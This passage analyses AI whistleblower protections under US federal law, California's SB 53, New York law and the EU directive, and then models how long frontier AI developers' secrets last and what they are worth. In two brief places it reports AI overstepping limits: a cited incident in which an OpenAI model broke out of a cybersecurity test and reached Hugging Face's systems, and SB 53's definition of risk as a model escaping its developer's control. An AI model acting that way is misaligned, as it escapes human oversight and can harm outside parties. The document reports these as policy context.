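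Rivals are also less likely to hear of a confidential report than of a leak to the press. In California's AI safety law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature finds that employees' reports may contain information that threatens public safety, so public access to them should be limited. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must summarise these reports every year for the legislature and the governor, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would expose an employee.

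### Revealing a trade secret in confidence

Sometimes an employee can't explain a problem to the government without revealing a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows for this. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney.

The rest of the provision, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, limits this immunity to people who disclose a secret only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. They can also put the secret in a court filing if the filing is sealed, and an employee who sues over retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. They cannot collect punitive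 damages or legal fees in a trade secret suit against an employee whose contract left it out.

The immunity has large gaps. It applies only to trade secret law, so it does not stop a company from dismissing the whistleblower. It does not excuse someone who broke into a colleague's account to get the evidence, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. The hardest problem for AI staff is that they must suspect a violation of the law, and a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken any. In that case, the safest course is to describe the danger without the technical details.

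### California's SB 53

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover contractors, or reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53, signed in September 2025, extended these protections to AI in two ways, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It created new legal duties for AI developers, which gives employees more violations to report. It also lets some employees report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law.

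The new duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the office a summary of their risk assessments every quarter. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report a breach of these rules and claim protection under section 1102.5.

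As of January 2026, according to LawAI, xAI and OpenAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. If a developer keeps its training runs secret, outsiders can't tell whether the law applies to it, so regulators may depend on an insider to tell them.

Only "covered employees" have the right to report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It might include everyone in information security, because the theft of model weights can count as a critical safety incident. But a court could limit it to a small safety team.

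The danger must be specific and substantial, and must come from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape its developer's or user's control; or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, which rules out a cyberattack directed by a person, however large.

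Covered employees can take such a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly. Every quarter, the company must share the reports with its directors and officers, except those accused in a report. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the system.

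An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and recover legal fees if the suit succeeds. The employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

A dispute at OpenAI illustrates why the rules on proof matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. SB 53 might not have covered her concerns, but in any such case the company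 holds most of the evidence about its motives.

The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more, although lawyers disagree about how much. LawAI expects employees who win to receive damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the remedies as ambiguous and predicts further litigation over them.

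A protected report may not lead to action, even if it is accurate. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### How fear of leaks narrowed SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, corporate officer or board member. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, restricted the new protections to covered employees. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would also have protected these groups, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

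Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said AI companies were worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. He thought protecting too many people would increase the number who might misuse the protection, and that the final law had to balance public safety against trade secrets. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name those involved.

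Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for narrowing who is covered. Covering more people would not have changed who could receive their reports, and it need not let contractors share secrets with competitors. More reports would mean more officials handling sensitive information, which carries some risk. But a contractor hired to test a model for dangerous abilities may have the best evidence of danger, and usually needs to know little about how the developer trained it.

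Covered staff can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, so one criticism in the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in describing the law as protecting most employees only after harm has occurred. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident does mostly require actual harm, but that definition determines which staff are covered rather than what they can report. The main difficulty is predicting whether a risk is large enough to pass the threshold, which could easily deter a cautious person from reporting it.

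### New York

New York's existing whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person might be hurt. Workers can report to a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body. Workers who suffer retaliation can sue for reinstatement and lost pay.

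OpenAI and an industry-funded political group lobbied to bring New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, closer to SB 53. The final version left AI whistleblowers under the state's existing law. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

Before that date, on 17 September 2026, the attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and did not name a company. The appeal also mentioned existing laws on data security, hacking and fraud, so workers could report violations of those laws before the RAISE Act took effect. In November James created a unit to enforce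 the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

An engineer in San Francisco could use the portal, and federal trade secret immunity would apply if they reported a suspected violation in confidence. But New York's employment law might not protect someone who works in California, so anonymity may be more useful to that engineer than any right to sue.

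### The European Union

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers important because spouses often both work in the AI industry. People can report inside the company or to a public authority, including through an anonymous channel run by the European Commission's AI Office.

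Unlike SB 53, the directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public. A person can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A person is not liable for revealing a trade secret if doing so was necessary to expose the breach. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason.

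This helps staff in Paris or Dublin more than those who work on frontier models in California, whose contracts are under American law. A whistleblower's report must also concern a breach of EU law, not just a danger. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models offered on the European market, so an American company that uses a model only internally may not be breaching the act.

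### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but workers in private industry are usually protected only if their complaint falls under a statute on another subject, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

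The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. According to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), it would protect current and former AI employees who report a violation of law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to the federal government, including Congress, or inside the company.

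The bill also covers reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. A person who reports such a failure would be helping to keep the company's secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for alleged leaking, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied the connection.

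Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away. Companies also could not use an arbitration clause to keep the dispute out of court.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill has most of what such a law needs. But it could leave unprotected contractors who test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap would matter a good deal because California and New York have written most of the specific rules for frontier developers.

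The bill has not left committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential legislation. The amendment was still awaiting a vote in August. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

### An example: a powerful model nobody outside knows about

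Suppose an engineer who manages chips at a large developer in California discovers that the company has been using an unannounced model for three months. The model can break into well-defended computer networks without human direction. The public has not heard of it and, as far as the engineer knows, neither has the government.

Keeping a powerful model secret is not illegal in itself, so the engineer has to ask whether the company broke one of its duties under SB 53. It may have left the model out of its quarterly risk summary, skipped a test that its own framework requires, or published a false statement about the model's most dangerous capabilities. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that one of these happened, not proof.

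If the company seems to have followed every rule, whether the engineer can report a catastrophic risk depends on their job. A colleague who assesses the model's hacking ability can report one, but the engineer probably can't, since managing chips is not obviously a safety role.

| What the employee does | Does California law protect them from retaliation? | Does federal law protect them from a trade secret claim? |
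|---|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general that the company left the model out of a required report | Yes, whatever their job | Yes, if they do so in confidence |
| Tells the attorney general that the model is a catastrophic risk, though the company has broken no law | Only if they are a covered employee | Doubtful, because they do not suspect a violation |
| Tells the attorney general only that a powerful model exists | No | No |
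| Shows a lawyer documents to find out whether the company broke the law | Not expressly | Yes, if that is their only purpose |
| Tells a journalist about the model | Not expressly | No |
| Explains the training method to a rival | No | No |

In the first two cases, the attorney general needs to know what the model can do, how the company uses it and what the company has said about it. The engineer can provide all of this without describing the training method. The engineer should not copy the model's weights as evidence, because they would add little to the report and taking them could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution.

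Disclosures to journalists are the most controversial. If any of the people who described unreleased models to Axios were employees, they took a legal risk. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises American law for punishing workers who tell the wrong audience and argues that protection should depend on the warning itself.

That argument is strongest when officials have ignored a report or have no power to act on it. The European rule accounts for this by letting people go public after the authorities fail to act. The main drawback of going public is that news of a capability can help rivals even if it doesn't reveal the method, as OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumour suggests. A public warning about a dangerous model could encourage other developers to build a similar one.

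### Contracts that forbid criticism

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It restricts more than a non-disclosure agreement, because a person can break it by repeating public facts or expressing an opinion. A company therefore doesn't need one to protect its trade secrets.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. William Saunders, a former researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that anyone who refused would lose all their equity in the company, and that those who signed couldn't tell anyone they had done so. For a long-serving employee, the shares could be worth far more than several years' salary.

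Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign, risking almost $2 million in shares he had already earned. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares because of the bad publicity, and a less prominent employee at a company that got less attention might have lost them. SB 53 does not specifically forbid companies from taking back a whistleblower's shares, though doing so because of a protected report would presumably count as retaliation.

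In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted to be free to warn the public, but accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

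Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about allegedly illegal restrictions in the company's contracts, according to Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. His bill was partly a response to such contracts.

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in London in autumn 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's growing military work. She told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google, and that she had decided to ignore the ban. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, and researchers petitioned managers to remove the restriction.

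Google said that it does not apply the clause to former employees and that it has internal channels for raising safety concerns. It stopped including the post-employment restriction in new contracts but left existing contracts unchanged, which is odd given that it says it won't enforce the restriction. One employee quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) said that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

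In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be a report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. Workers can report fairly easily to their employer or a suitable regulator, but must meet stricter conditions before going to the press. The act does not protect general criticism, such as an argument that Google should refuse military contracts. A researcher who isn't sure whether the act protects a statement may prefer to say nothing.

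Without the DeepMind clause, researchers would still have to keep confidential information such as training methods secret, but they could say publicly that they think the company is taking too much risk.

### Resigning to raise the alarm

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that public attention to AI risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

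Both warnings, as reported, were about risk and the companies' conduct, so a rival could not use either to improve a model. They were also hard for outsiders to check, since saying a culture is broken gives less evidence than identifying a test the company skipped. Confidentiality terms may force people to be this general.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had endorsed the 2024 letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He urged staff who care about safety to quit the leading developers. If enough of them did, companies would lose skilled people and find it harder to present themselves as responsible.

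The main objection is that the people most willing to report a problem would no longer be there to see it. If person $i$ would report a particular problem with probability $q_i$, and each decides independently, the probability that at least one person reports it is

$$P=1-\prod_i(1-q_i)$$

Suppose 20 people know that a company has hidden a dangerous test result. Ten of them care a great deal about safety, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The other ten each have a 2% chance. The chance of at least one report is about 91%. If the first ten resign before the test, that chance falls to about 18%, even though half the witnesses remain.

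These numbers are invented, and in practice colleagues influence one another. One person's resignation might encourage others to speak or frighten them into silence. But the example shows why it matters who leaves as well as how many. Someone in Robinson's old job, leading the writing of a company's safety reports, is unusually well placed to notice a false one.

Current employees can sometimes speak openly too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly estimated the risk of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% while working there, though he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic evidently tolerated that, but it might respond differently to an employee who accused it of hiding a particular model.

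Bengio's advice makes more sense for someone who has already reported a problem without result, or whose work mainly makes models more capable. The case for staying is stronger for someone who can see evidence of danger that few others can, unless independent assessors inside the company have the same access. SB 53 protects an "employee", so someone who reports a problem before resigning probably has a clearer legal claim than someone who resigns first. The federal bill would remove that doubt by covering former employees, but it could not give them access to information about what the company did after they left.

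## How long a secret lasts and what it is worth

The value of an AI developer's secret depends on how long rivals take to learn it and how much it would improve their models. Outsiders can tell fairly well when two important secrets stopped being secret: how to train models that reason in steps, and how to divide computing power between a model's size and the amount of training text.

### How two secrets ended

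| Date | Event | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Reporters reveal OpenAI's Q* project | That OpenAI had made progress on school-level mathematics |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1, its first reasoning model | That the approach works, and improves with more training and more thinking time |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model | That a second company could do it |
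| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model and a paper on its training | Most of a working method |

OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems at length. It didn't explain how it rewarded good reasoning, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly so that competitors couldn't train on it.

DeepSeek then published its own method. Its engineers had the model attempt each mathematics or programming problem several times, checked the answers by computer, and adjusted the weights in favour of the better attempts. They also described two approaches that had failed for them, which other developers could now avoid: scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible steps as a chess program does.

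No rival released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 in the ten months after the press learned of Q*, but DeepSeek previewed one ten weeks after o1 came out. Rivals probably learned more from a working model than from a project's name. DeepSeek also had a head start, because in February 2024 it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for its R1 model. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have developed R1 entirely independently. Moonshot described a similar method in the same week that R1 was released.

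Some companies may have taken much longer to get the full benefit of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argued in November 2026, in a running page of short posts called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning training, more than a year later, though many people credit AI coding agents instead. If nostalgebraist is right, a leading developer needed most of a year after DeepSeek's paper to make full use of a published idea.

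The other secret can be stated in a few words: train a smaller model on more text. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

$$C\approx 6WD$$

where $W$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens of text. With a fixed budget $C$, a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws for OpenAI. They implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

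In March 2022 DeepMind concluded in its Chinchilla paper that when computing power grows tenfold, model size and training data should each grow about 3.2 times. Its Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger and had taken about the same computing power to train.

Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. It is unclear how long they had known, or whether the two companies discovered it separately. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI about a year earlier and could have brought the finding with them. The secret became public because DeepMind also discovered it and published it. DeepMind now delays some papers by six months, so a similar finding might stay private longer.

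### Two and a half months of foresight

Shlegeris arrived at his estimate of 2.5 months by imagining a choice between a job at a frontier developer and a crystal ball. The job would give him the usual access to one company's private information. The crystal ball would show him everything he would otherwise know $n$ months from now. His estimate is the value of $n$ that would make the two equally useful for making AI go well. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like someone to survey this properly.

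The estimate depends partly on how early insiders learn what new models can do. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By 2026 competition was pushing companies to release models sooner, and Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after its staff started using it. Shlegeris thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train models to be safe, and that new algorithms have historically mattered least.

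A competitor would have different priorities, so it might give quite a different number. The crystal ball also shows news from every company and university, while the job reveals only one company's secrets. Those secrets could therefore last much longer than 2.5 months on average and still be worth only 2.5 months of foresight to Shlegeris. He also hears more rumours than most outsiders, which makes the job less valuable to him.

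Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 offer a rough check on part of this, how far developers' internal models are ahead of their products. The figures include pretraining loss, which developers had rarely shared. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published his company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, accepting that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

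OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Cotra and Denain estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. At that pace, the gap is just over two months of progress.

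Anthropic's figures suggest a similar gap. In September it had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's version of Epoch's index. Fable 5.2, still its strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4. Both gaps are close to Shlegeris's number, but they measure how far each company's products trail its internal models. A rival may need more or less time than that to catch up.

A month's lead may also be worth more than it used to be. From 2022 to 2025 OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year, so 2.5 months at the 2026 pace brings a larger improvement than a year did then. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on measures of what finished models can do has not sped up as much.

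Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow sharply. A company that used AI to speed up its own research and pulled clearly ahead would face less pressure to release its models. Outsiders would then learn less at a time when each month of delay mattered more.

### An illustrative model of a secret's life

A simple formula can combine job moves with independent rediscovery. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

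Suppose $N$ people know an insight. Each has a yearly rate $m$ of moving to a rival, and anyone who moves has a probability $q$ of passing the insight on. Recruits therefore reveal it at a rate of $Nmq$ a year. Rivals also rediscover it independently at a rate of $r$ a year. If these events happen at random and at steady rates, the probability that the insight is still secret after $t$ years is

$$S(t)=e^{-(Nmq+r)t}$$

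The median life, by which half of such secrets have reached a rival, is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{Nmq+r}$$

Suppose 50 people know the insight, $m$ is 0.15 and $q$ is 0.2. Then $Nmq$ is 1.5, and the results are:

| Rediscovery rate $r$ | Median life | Still secret after a year | Ended by a job move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 3.3 months | 8% | 60% |
| 0.2 a year | 4.9 months | 18% | 88% |

Making rediscovery five times rarer adds only about seven weeks to the median life, because people who change jobs reveal most of these secrets anyway. If the secret is too large for anyone to memorize, such as a complete training system, $q$ is close to zero and only rediscovery matters. The median life is then 8.3 months if $r$ is 1 and almost three and a half years if $r$ is 0.2.

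The value of $m$ may be somewhat high. OpenAI's two-year retention rate implies that about 18% of recruits left each year. Of Google DeepMind's leavers, 60% joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same share of OpenAI's leavers went to rivals, $m$ would be about 0.11, and the two median lives would be 4.0 and 6.4 months. Nobody has measured $q$, which must vary a lot between a one-line trick and a method that takes a team to apply.

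OpenAI's reasoning method apparently stayed secret longer than the values in the table would suggest, since they give a secret only a 12% to 24% chance of lasting ten months. OpenAI may have been lucky, or its restrictions on who could discuss the project may have worked. A rival may also have learned of the method earlier but not yet been able to use it. One case can't settle this, especially since people tend to remember the secrets that lasted.

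The formula leaves out gossip, leaks and break-ins, each of which would shorten the secret's life. It also treats departures as independent, although researchers often leave in groups. When the same number of people leave in groups, there are fewer separate chances for the secret to get out, so it tends to last longer. Finally, the formula treats a secret as lost once one rival has it, even if that rival needs months to use it and the others still know nothing.

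Rediscovery is the hardest part to estimate. Academics reinvented public-key cryptography a few years after British intelligence had discovered it in secret. Rediscovery seems especially likely among AI developers, because their researchers have similar training and work on the same problems. But $r$ is unlikely to stay constant. A rival that sees a working reasoning model will put more people on the problem, so $r$ rises when the developer releases a product or word of its success gets out. Withholding a model may therefore protect the method behind it by hiding that the method works.

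The physicist David Robert Grimes built a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. He calculated the probability that someone has exposed a plot after $t$ years as

$$L(t)=1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that any one person exposes it in a given year. He estimated $p$ from three secrets that did come out, including the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His figure, chosen to favour the conspirators, was about four in a million. Even so, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would very probably have come out within four years.

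In the AI illustration, the equivalent of Grimes's $p$ is $mq$, or 0.03, which is more than 7,000 times higher. At Grimes's rate, 50 people would typically keep a secret for over 3,000 years. The rates differ mostly because Grimes counted public exposure by people with strong reasons to keep quiet, whereas an AI researcher can take a lawful, well-paid job at a rival and pass on an idea without meaning to. Grimes also needed no rediscovery rate, because nobody can independently rediscover a plot that only its members carried out. Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to how long technical secrets last.

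### Turning months into effective compute

A lead in algorithms lets a developer get more out of the same chips. Effective compute measures this by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms become $g$ times more efficient each year, a developer that is $k$ months ahead has

$$g^{k/12}$$

times the effective compute of a rival with the same chips.

Estimates of $g$ vary. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that reaching a given test score took 7.5 times more computing power in early 2023 than in late 2024, a gain of roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a single scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

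| Lead | Threefold yearly progress | Sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Shlegeris's estimate) | 1.26 times | 1.45 times |
| 3.3 months (illustration, $r=1$) | 1.35 times | 1.64 times |
| 4.9 months (illustration, $r=0.2$) | 1.57 times | 2.08 times |
| 10 months (from the Q* reports to o1) | 2.50 times | 4.45 times |

A 2.5-month lead in everything is therefore worth about as much as having 26% to 45% more chips, but it reduces a model's errors by a smaller percentage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that under the Chinchilla laws, a developer needs roughly 90 times more training compute to halve the error rate. By the same relationship, 26% more effective compute removes about 3.5% of errors, and 45% more removes about 5.6%.

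How much that improvement matters depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One wants correct answers to tasks of a fixed length, so a better model is of little use once cheaper models are nearly always right. The other wants an AI that can work alone for as long as possible. That time has no upper limit, so the best model keeps its advantage. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between leaders and followers eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum, but can persist on measures without one. A withheld model that speeds up research is probably like the second engineer's case, because its developer can keep using extra ability to build the next model.

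The table would overstate the value of almost any single insight. A year's progress is the combined result of many improvements, and a rival that lacks one of them probably has most of the others. Suppose 20 equally useful insights produced a threefold gain in a year. Each would multiply effective compute by only

$$3^{1/20}\approx 1.06$$

Even with sixfold progress, each would be worth only about 9%. The rival will also have found some insights the leader lacks, so the leader's net advantage is smaller than the combined value of its secrets.

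Experiments on small models also suggest that individual improvements are modest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and changes to the models and how they learned made it 3.7 times more efficient. That 3.7-fold gain is about 24% a year for all the public modelling ideas together. A competitor might therefore gain more from learning how a developer selects and cleans its data than from learning a clever design.

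Some insights are worth much more when a developer trains larger models. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers, in which a design that activates only part of the model for each word saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times more efficient. Small experiments may miss such gains, and the same secret could be nearly worthless to a startup but very valuable to another frontier developer.

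A rare breakthrough can also be worth far more than a typical improvement, and reasoning training seems to have been one. It gave developers a new way to turn computing power into ability, so the average ordinary improvement is a poor measure of its value.

### Is know-how or computing power worth more?

Mertens and colleagues found evidence that computing power explains nearly all of a leader's advantage, which would mean rivals gain little from its secrets. Kaplan argues that algorithms explain most of it, in which case rivals may gain a lot.

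Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10} C+\delta_{\text{period}}+\nu_{\text{company}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score and $C$ is the computing power used to train it. The term $\delta$ captures progress that all developers shared, and $\nu$ captures a company's lasting advantage over others with the same computing power. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage the company's "secret sauce", though it includes good data and engineering as well as secret methods. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is specific to the model.

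They used the equation to explain the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The left side of the equation, known as log-odds, rose by about 2.5:

| Source of the change | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Company-specific advantage | +0.3 |
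| Everything particular to the model | −1.3 |

GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times more computing power, which accounts for more than the entire improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power and conclude that a company is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to it.

Know-how mattered much more for small models than for leading ones. Among the main developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and company-specific advantages contributed about as much to this drop as shared progress did. This suggests that a stolen technique is more useful for building a good small model than for overtaking the leader.

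The equation implies that OpenAI used computing power about ten times more efficiently than small developers, and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The comparison also exaggerates how far the frontier moved because it starts with Llama 2. GPT-4 was already on sale when Meta released that model, and was considerably stronger.

Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of computing power for large models whose developers publish no figures. When they repeated the analysis without those models, computing power was still the main source of progress at the frontier, but this check excluded many of the models whose secrets matter most.

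Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had long overestimated how much computing power this training used.

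Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, helps explain the disagreement:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but both reasoning models scored higher, even though their pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4o's. Similarly, Anthropic's 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

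Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4.5 as the end point of their frontier comparison. They excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much computing power those models use while answering. Their frontier therefore leaves out the most important new method of the period. When they added the ten models back, scale accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

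Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures the same way. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to reasoning and other training after the first stage. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison with its oldest models, but would not affect the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

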